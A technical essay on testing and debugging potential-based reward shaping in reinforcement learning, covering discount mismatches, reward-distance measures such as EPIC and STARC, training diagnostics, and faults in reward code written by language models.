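If two two-step paths share their first and last states, their discounted sums of shaping rewards should be equal. When the middle states have potentials 5 and 1, the learner's discount is 0.99 and the shaping code omits the discount, the sums differ by 0.04. Computing this difference requires only the shaping rewards and the learner's discount, so the check also works on a potential hidden inside a neural network.

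If every diamond has zero difference, and any two transitions out of the same state can be extended to meet again one step later, the reward is conservative. A maze meets the second condition if the agent can undo every move, since both routes can return to where they started. A maze with a one-way door may not meet it. If one action leads through the door and another leads elsewhere, no diamond compares the two, and an error there could go unnoticed.

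To detect reward centring, the test needs diamonds that include a terminal state. Centring shifts every reward by a constant b, which normally cancels between two routes of equal length because both contain it equally often. It doesn't cancel if one route ends the episode on the first step and the other ends it on the second. The first route spends its second step in the terminal state, where the agent receives nothing, so the constant contributes a difference of γb.

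The discount is part of the graph's definition, so whether a reward is a gradient depends on the discount used in the test. The reward Φ(s′) − Φ(s) passes every diamond check at γ = 1, but at γ = 0.99 it fails on any diamond whose two middle states have different potentials.

### Distances that ignore correct shaping

Another line of work measures how far apart two reward functions are while ignoring differences that don't matter. Gleave and colleagues wanted to compare a learned reward with the true one without training an agent on each. Their measure, EPIC, first converts each reward to a standard form:

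C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where E averages over states S and S′ and actions A drawn independently. The added terms cancel any correct shaping. EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a sample of transitions and reports √((1 − ρ)/2). The result is 0 for rewards that differ only by correct shaping, a positive scale or a constant, and 1 for exact opposites.

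A tester could therefore compare the task reward with the shaped reward and expect 0. Putting a shaping term with discount γ_S into the formula shows how the answer depends on the assumed discount γ. What remains is

(γ_S − γ)(Φ(s′) − average Φ),

which is the familiar residual with its mean removed. If the tester enters the learner's discount, a mismatch gives a positive distance. If the tester enters the one from the shaping code, the distance is 0 whatever the learner uses.

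Even with the right discount, the EPIC distance can be so small that a sampled estimate could easily miss the error. If the standard form of the task reward varies as much as the potential and is unrelated to it, leaving out a discount of 0.99 gives a distance of only 0.005. In one of Gleave and colleagues' tests, a 17-second run of EPIC had 95% confidence intervals up to 0.023 wide, and a run of nearly two hours had intervals up to 0.006 wide.

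A distance of 0.005 isn't necessarily harmless either. Gleave and colleagues prove an upper bound on how much return an agent can lose by optimising the wrong reward, which contains the factor 16/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a distance of 0.005 gives a bound of at least eight times the overall size of the reward function. The actual loss may be smaller, but the bound accounts for the small errors an agent can collect on every step.

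EPIC also has a practical drawback for testing code because it draws S and S′ independently, so it needs rewards for impossible transitions, such as a jump across a maze. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward may be inaccurate on transitions unlike its training data. A wrapper that adds shaping during a run can't evaluate impossible transitions unless the programmer separates the reward calculation from the environment.

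Jenner and colleagues offer a standard form for rewards that uses only possible transitions. For each state, they subtract the discounted rewards on incoming transitions from the rewards on outgoing ones. Among all reward functions that differ only by correct shaping, exactly one makes this difference zero at every state, and that one is the standard form. It also has the smallest sum of squares. In a small environment, a programmer can compute the standard form of the shaping rewards alone. If the shaping is correct, the result is zero. Otherwise, the result is the part of the shaping rewards that no potential can produce.

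Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, introduced a family of distances that also take into account how the environment behaves. One version replaces each reward with the average over possible next states of

R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′),

where V is the value of some fixed policy under that same reward. This removes correct shaping for the reason the zero-reward test works: shaping lowers the value of every policy by Φ(s), so the changes in V cancel the shaping term. After rescaling, the distance between two rewards is zero exactly when they rank all policies the same way.

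With the extra information, this version had a correlation of 0.856 with the return an agent loses by optimising the wrong reward, compared with 0.778 for EPIC, on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random 32-state environments. One reason is that EPIC can assign a large distance to equivalent rewards. Skalse and Abate show that this distance can be almost 1 when two rewards have the same average for every action but divide it differently among random outcomes.

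STARC also depends on the discount, which appears in both V and the formula. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states the zero-distance result for one discount and one set of transition probabilities. Two rewards at distance zero under a discount of 0.99 may rank policies differently for a learner that uses 0.999.

Sample-based estimates of STARC are also unsuitable for a pass-or-fail test. Skalse and colleagues compared a reward for a simulated robot arm with a correctly shaped copy of it. The true distance was 0, but the estimate was about 0.9, compared with 1.4 for a random reward and 1.7 for the original reward negated. They attribute the error to the estimation method, which sums absolute values, so random errors accumulate instead of cancelling. The estimates still ranked the rewards in the right order.

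Neither distance changes when a constant is added to every reward. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) lists this shift among the changes that preserve the best policy, but that is true only in tasks that never end. For episodic tasks, the tester has to include the terminal state's transitions to itself, with a reward of zero. The constant is then no longer added to every transition, so the shift can change the distance.

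When the programmer wrote the potential, regression is faster and more precise than either distance, and it identifies the fault. The distances are more useful for learned rewards whose potential is unknown. In a small environment, the tester can compute them exactly instead of sampling.

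## Diagnosing a training run that may have broken shaping

An agent can get stuck even if its reward passed every test before training. Either the reward favours the wrong behaviour, or the reward is fine and the agent has failed to learn the right behaviour. The agent can look much the same in both cases, so the programmer needs good logs and a few controlled changes to tell them apart.

### What to log

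For each episode, the program should record the task reward and the shaping separately, each as a plain sum and as a sum discounted with γ_L. It should also record the episode's length, its first and last potentials, and whether it ended in success, in failure or at the time limit. Averages are best computed separately for each outcome, because the overall average changes with the mix of outcomes even if the average for each outcome stays the same.

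An evaluation can easily log the wrong reward. According to Stable-Baselines3's *Evaluation Helper* page, the library's evaluation function reports rewards and episode lengths as modified by wrappers, unless the user applies the `Monitor` wrapper before any other. If `Monitor` is innermost and shaping is applied outside it, the evaluation reports the task reward.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also logged behaviour: the share of episodes in which a state repeats, the share of steps that return to a visited state, timeouts in which the agent never got past the barrier, and deaths in the first 500,000 training steps. When the agent always takes the action it rates highest, the first measure adds little because it equals the timeout rate. Their mazes have at most 196 states (49 open squares and four directions to face), so an episode that times out at 324 steps must repeat one. Because the agent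 has no memory and the maze doesn't change, an agent that repeats a state keeps looping until it times out. The share of steps that return to a visited state, measured while the agent still acts partly at random, is more informative. In the lava maze it was 0.299 with the straight-line potential and 0.093 with the shortest-path potential.

The most useful number to log is the discrepancy between the shaping received and the shaping the theorem requires:

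D = Σγ^t(received reward − task reward) + Φ(s_0) − γ^TΦ(s_T).

This is the single-episode test from the previous section, run continuously. With correct shaping, D is zero for every episode, whatever the agent does. Logging D during training catches errors that appear only later, such as a discount schedule that the shaping code doesn't follow. If a normaliser is on, D should be computed twice, once from the rewards that enter it and once from the rewards that leave it, divided by the current scale.

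If D isn't zero, the code has a bug, but the bug may not be causing the symptom. To check, the programmer can compare the total discounted reward the learner received in a recorded failure and a recorded success from the same starting state. If the failure earned more, the reward favours failing. If the success earned more and the agent still keeps failing, the problem is probably in learning or exploration. The success should be a good one, produced by a script if necessary, because a lucky success after 300 steps earns little under any reward.

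### Symptoms with more than one cause

Each of the usual symptoms can come from a faulty reward, but correct shaping can produce it too:

| Pattern in the logs | Errors that can cause it | How it can arise with correct shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped score rises while task score stalls | A residual the agent can keep collecting | A negative potential raises the undiscounted score of long episodes |
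| Agent waits beside the goal | Missing γ with a positive potential; a clipped goal reward | Finishing costs the whole potential at once, and the agent hasn't learned that waiting only postpones the cost |
| Episodes end early | Missing γ with a negative potential; subtracting a positive mean | Any ending pays −Φ(s) at once, and the agent hasn't learned that it would get the same total by carrying on |
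| Potential climbs and falls again and again | Clipping; a one-sided bonus; outdated potentials in a replay buffer | The agent can't find the way on and wanders |

The last pattern can occur without shaping. Khabibullaev and Dandekar examined five agents trained on the task reward alone in the lava maze with a 7 × 7 view. When the agents took their highest-rated actions, they never died, but in 38% of episodes they ran in loops until time ran out. When they acted partly at random, they had not crossed the lava line in 88% of their timeouts. They had failed to find the opening, and they received no bonus for circling.

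The timing of failures helps a little in identifying their cause, because a learning problem often fades as the agent gains experience, while the effect of a wrong incentive tends to grow. The unshaped agents died in 61% of episodes during the first 50,000 steps, but after about 100,000 steps nearly all their failures were timeouts. A burst of early deaths is therefore weak evidence of a bug. Persistent failure isn't proof of one, because some agents with correct shaping never recover.

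A difference in scores can also come from code unrelated to the reward. Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *LocusRL*, trained a language model to play Connect Four, with and without an extra reward for individual moves. It won 65 of 180 games with the extra reward and 75 without. The whole ten-win gap came from one of three training seeds, and from the same game repeated ten times. After 18 identical moves, the model trained with the extra reward could have won at once in either of two columns. It proposed a full column instead, used up its three attempts, and the program's fallback rule chose a losing move for it. Across seven more training seeds, the score was higher with the extra reward for two, lower for two and the same for three.

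### Correct shaping and agents that never learned

Khabibullaev and Dandekar's maze without lava is the best-documented case of correct shaping that looks broken. The agent had to find the single opening in a wall on a 9 × 9 grid. It saw only a 5 × 5 patch and had no memory. The potential was again minus the shortest-path distance relative to its starting value, and the shaping used the correct formula with the learner's own discount of 0.99.

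Seven of the ten shaped runs ended with success rates between 0.94 and 1.00. The other three never learned the task, and almost all their training episodes lasted the full 324 steps. All ten unshaped agents with the same view learned it, as did all ten shaped agents with a 7 × 7 view.

In the failed runs, the discounted reward that PPO maximises favoured reaching the goal by a wide margin, but the agents still didn't learn to reach it. A timeout earns about 0.97, nearly all of it from the fixed term −Φ(s_0) = 1. Reaching the goal in 20 steps earns the same 1 plus a discounted task reward of 0.78. The undiscounted scores reverse this order, with timeouts at 2.51 to 2.77 and successes at 2.11 to 2.14, which makes it look as though the reward encouraged the agent to loiter.

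A missing γ wouldn't have explained the loops. With this negative potential, omitting γ would have lowered the return for standing at the start from about 0.96 to 0, while a 20-step success would still have earned about 1.7. Before blaming an error, it helps to work out whether it raises or lowers the return for the observed behavior.

PPO learns from single steps and short stretches as well as whole episodes, so the small bonus for standing still might still have misled it. To test this, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to every non-terminal potential, which turned the bonus into a penalty, and trained ten more agents with the same seeds. Seeds 4 and 6 never learned. Seed 4 had also failed before the shift, but seed 6 had not. Seeds 5 and 8, which had failed before, learned this time. The share of episodes with loops was 0.47, compared with 0.41 before the shift, and the 95% interval for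 the difference ran from −0.27 to +0.37. They conclude that the per-step term alone doesn't explain the failures, and they don't identify the cause.

However, the shift also changed the shaping reward for the last step into the goal. The shortest path in this maze is 12 squares, so that reward fell from +0.08 to −0.92. The task reward for a 20-step success is 0.94, which leaves a total of about 0.03 for reaching the goal. After more than 30 steps, the total is negative. The discounted return of the episode is still correct, but the step that should be most noticeable to an untrained agent earns almost no reward. After 500,000 steps, five of the ten shifted runs were still succeeding in fewer than 5% of training episodes, compared with three before the shift, so the shift may have replaced one obstacle with another.

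Shaping may not have caused the failures. If three of the 20 shaped and unshaped runs with this view had been going to fail regardless of shaping, all three would have fallen in the shaped group by chance about one time in ten. The paper offers two untested explanations: that the critic can't learn V − Φ from so small a view, and that the running normaliser gave the shaping an unsuitable scale. The experiments cover two small mazes and one PPO configuration with default settings, and normalisation was on in every run. The authors chose the shift after seeing the first results, so they call that test exploratory.

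### Changing one thing at a time

If you suspect a discount mismatch from the logs, the simplest test is to change only γ_S and keep the same random seeds. Changing γ_L would also change how far ahead the agent plans, making any improvement hard to interpret. Faster learning after changing γ_S doesn't prove that the old reward favoured the wrong behaviour, because the shaping discount also affects the sign of many single-step rewards, and Grześ's agents sometimes learned faster with the discount missing. It is stronger evidence if the change alters which recorded episode has the higher discounted return.

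It is better to test wrappers one at a time, and to neutralise a wrapper rather than delete it. The programmer can raise a clipping limit until no reward reaches it, or freeze a normaliser at its latest scale so that the learner still receives rewards of the usual size. Each test needs a matching pair of runs without shaping. Suppose that neutralising the clip raises the success rate from 40% to 90% with shaping, and from 50% to 95% without. The clip was harmful, but only five of the 50 points gained with shaping are related to shaping.

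Reversing the sign of the potential tests whether the shaping reaches the learner. If the shaping formula is correct, the reversal leaves the best policy unchanged but should usually make learning worse. If learning doesn't change, the shaping probably isn't reaching the learner, for example because a replay buffer stores rewards from before the shaping wrapper.

Luan and colleagues ran a test of this kind with a rule-based reward for good moves. Agents trained only on the result of the game won 57.2% of 180 games. Agents also given the move reward won 46.7%, and those given it with the sign reversed won 2.8%. The reward clearly influenced learning, but neither sign helped. It wasn't potential-based, so reversing it could also have changed which policy was best. In their main experiments, the extra reward came from a stored table that had an entry for only 34% to 43% of lookups, so the learner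 often received no extra reward.

### Shifting the potential by a constant

Adding a constant c to every non-terminal potential separates correct shaping from shaping without γ. With correct shaping, as shown earlier, every completed episode loses exactly c in discounted return. Without γ, the agent loses c only on the last step, so in an episode of T steps the shift contributes

−cγ^{T−1}.

This depends on T, so the best episode length can change with c. A positive c makes it pay to postpone the end, and a negative c makes it pay to hurry. As an example, take γ_L = 0.99, potentials that start at zero everywhere, and an agent that can finish in 10 steps for a reward of 1 or in 50 steps for a reward of 2:

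| Constant c, γ left out | Finish in 10 steps | Finish in 50 steps | Never finish | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.74 | 2.44 | 0 | 10 steps |
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.22 | 0 | 50 steps |
| 3 | −1.83 | −0.61 | 0 | Never finish |

With correct shaping, every entry would be the c = 0 value minus c, and the 50-step plan would always win.

This test needs no training, because the programmer can recompute the rewards of recorded episodes with the shifted potential. If the code is correct, the shift lowers the discounted return of every completed episode by c. If an episode is cut off after T steps and its last potential keeps its ordinary value, the return falls by c(1 − γ^T) instead, which is about 4% less than c at 324 steps.

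Retraining with a shifted potential gives a less clear answer because, as Müller and Kudenko showed, the constant affects how the agent explores even when the formula is right. A tabular Q-learner avoids this problem. By Wiewiora's equivalence, raising the potentials by c and lowering all initial Q-values by c should cancel exactly. A learner with both changes and a learner with neither will then choose the same actions throughout training if they share a random seed (apart from rounding). If γ is missing from the shaping term, their Q-values stop differing by exactly c after the first updates. The next state's lower value changes the target by −γc, but the shaping term no longer supplies the remaining −(1 − γ)c. With a neural network, lowering the critic's initial output by c only roughly cancels the shift in the potentials.

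### Reward code written by language models

Language models now write many shaping rewards, often as free-form code without a potential function. Hounwanou and colleagues point out that two well-known such systems, Text2Reward and Eureka, therefore lack the guarantee of policy invariance. Wang and colleagues studied how such rewards fail and whether a language model can repair them.

In the main experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote a reward function for a grid task, and PPO trained an agent on it in a 500-episode trial. If the agent's success rate was below 95%, Haiku received its own code, the results and a list of suspected faults, and wrote a new version. After up to three revisions, a new agent trained for 3,000 episodes.

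An audit found two recurring faults. One was "reward flooding", in which small rewards on every step outweigh the task reward. In a task where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, one function gave 0.02 for each step forward. The agent walked in circles and succeeded about 5% of the time. The second fault was misreading the environment, such as confusing the numbers that stand for actions. More rarely, the shaping was too weak to matter.

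One repair shows how similar flooding is to a missing discount. The first version of the reward for the same task gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key. With a discount of 0.99, the per-step reward could add up to 1, as much as the largest possible reward for the whole task. The 0.01 also equals the residual that a missing γ would leave on each step at a potential of 1. The trial agent succeeded in 29% of episodes. Removing the per-step reward and adding a bonus for progress across the room raised this to 67%, and the final version reached 99% after full training.

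The repaired function still isn't potential-based. It gives one-time bonuses for the key and the door and never takes them back, and it adds a penalty for standing around. Turning the milestones into potentials would be straightforward. The potential would be 0 at the start, 0.2 with the key, 0.45 with the door open and 0 at the end, and the shaping formula would use the learner's γ.

Across ten seeds, repeated revision raised success from 58.3% to 97.6% on the key-and-door task and from 31.2% to 86.7% on a harder task with a corridor. But the prompt for the revised versions also warned about common faults. When Wang and colleagues gave the first attempt the same warnings and a full description of the environment, the advantage of revision shrank. Across three language models and two tasks, none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.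 Much of the benefit seems to have come from telling the model in advance what to avoid.

Their main alarm also raised false alerts. It fired when an episode's average shaped reward exceeded 0.5 while the success rate was below 20%. In a small three-seed test, switching the alarm off raised success on the corridor task from 71% to 100%. Simulated running tasks have no definition of success, so the recorded success rate was always zero, while the reward was in the thousands. The alarm fired every time, and the model responded by removing useful parts of the reward. The rule would also have fired on Khabibullaev and Dandekar's three failed runs, where the shaping was correct. An alarm based on D would avoid this, but it needs a known potential, which free-form reward code doesn't provide.

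It is safer to let the model supply only the potential and keep the formula in fixed code. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* does this with a potential learned from a model's preferences, and Hounwanou and colleagues do it with a language model's progress scores.

Fixed code can still contain a mistake. In the algorithm that Hounwanou and colleagues published, the score depends on the agent's current subgoal, such as "open the door". The shaping term uses the same subgoal g for both states:

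γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g).

If the agent completes the subgoal on that step, the next shaping term subtracts Φ(s′, g′), the score for the new subgoal g′. The potential on arrival and the potential on departure then differ, and the agent keeps

γ[Φ(s′, g) − Φ(s′, g′)].

If a completed subgoal scores 1 and a new one 0, the agent gains almost 1 each time it completes a subgoal and never loses that gain. The system also replans periodically, so an agent could collect the gain again if a new plan repeated an old subgoal. The proof treats the state and subgoal together as one larger state, which requires the shaping term to be γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g). The numerical check used a task without subgoals, so it couldn't reveal the difference. Logging D would show it at the first change of subgoal.

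### What a paper should report

Readers can check a claim of policy invariance only if the paper gives the formula that the training run actually used. They need both discounts, the potential and its range, its value at terminal states and at time limits, and the order of the wrappers with any clipping limits. If the run used a normaliser, they also need to know whether it subtracted the mean and whether its scale was frozen. Bahrpeyma asks authors to describe such details in the paper and not only in the source code.

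Leaving them out makes results hard to use later. Khabibullaev and Dandekar reviewed earlier work on distance-based rewards and found that most of the evidence for distances that account for obstacles came from studies that didn't use the exact potential-based formula. In one of them, a drone flying at its highest speed succeeded in 43.75% of attempts with a shortest-path distance and in none with a straight-line distance. Results like this can't show how the two distances would compare as potentials.

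Bahrpeyma proposes comparing methods whose shaping changes during training against no shaping, the best fixed potential, and the same method with its shaping frozen, all tuned with similar effort. He also wants at least one run with a deliberately misleading potential, and scores on the task reward throughout training. He proposes this as a standard for future work and didn't check how many published studies meet it. For a claim of policy invariance, the value of D for each type of outcome would be easy to add.

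Papers should also show every run. Three runs failed in the maze without lava, but the average score of 0.65 over training doesn't show this, because ten mediocre agents could produce the same average. The number of independent training runs matters more than the number of test games, since a thousand games played by one trained agent still test only one training run.
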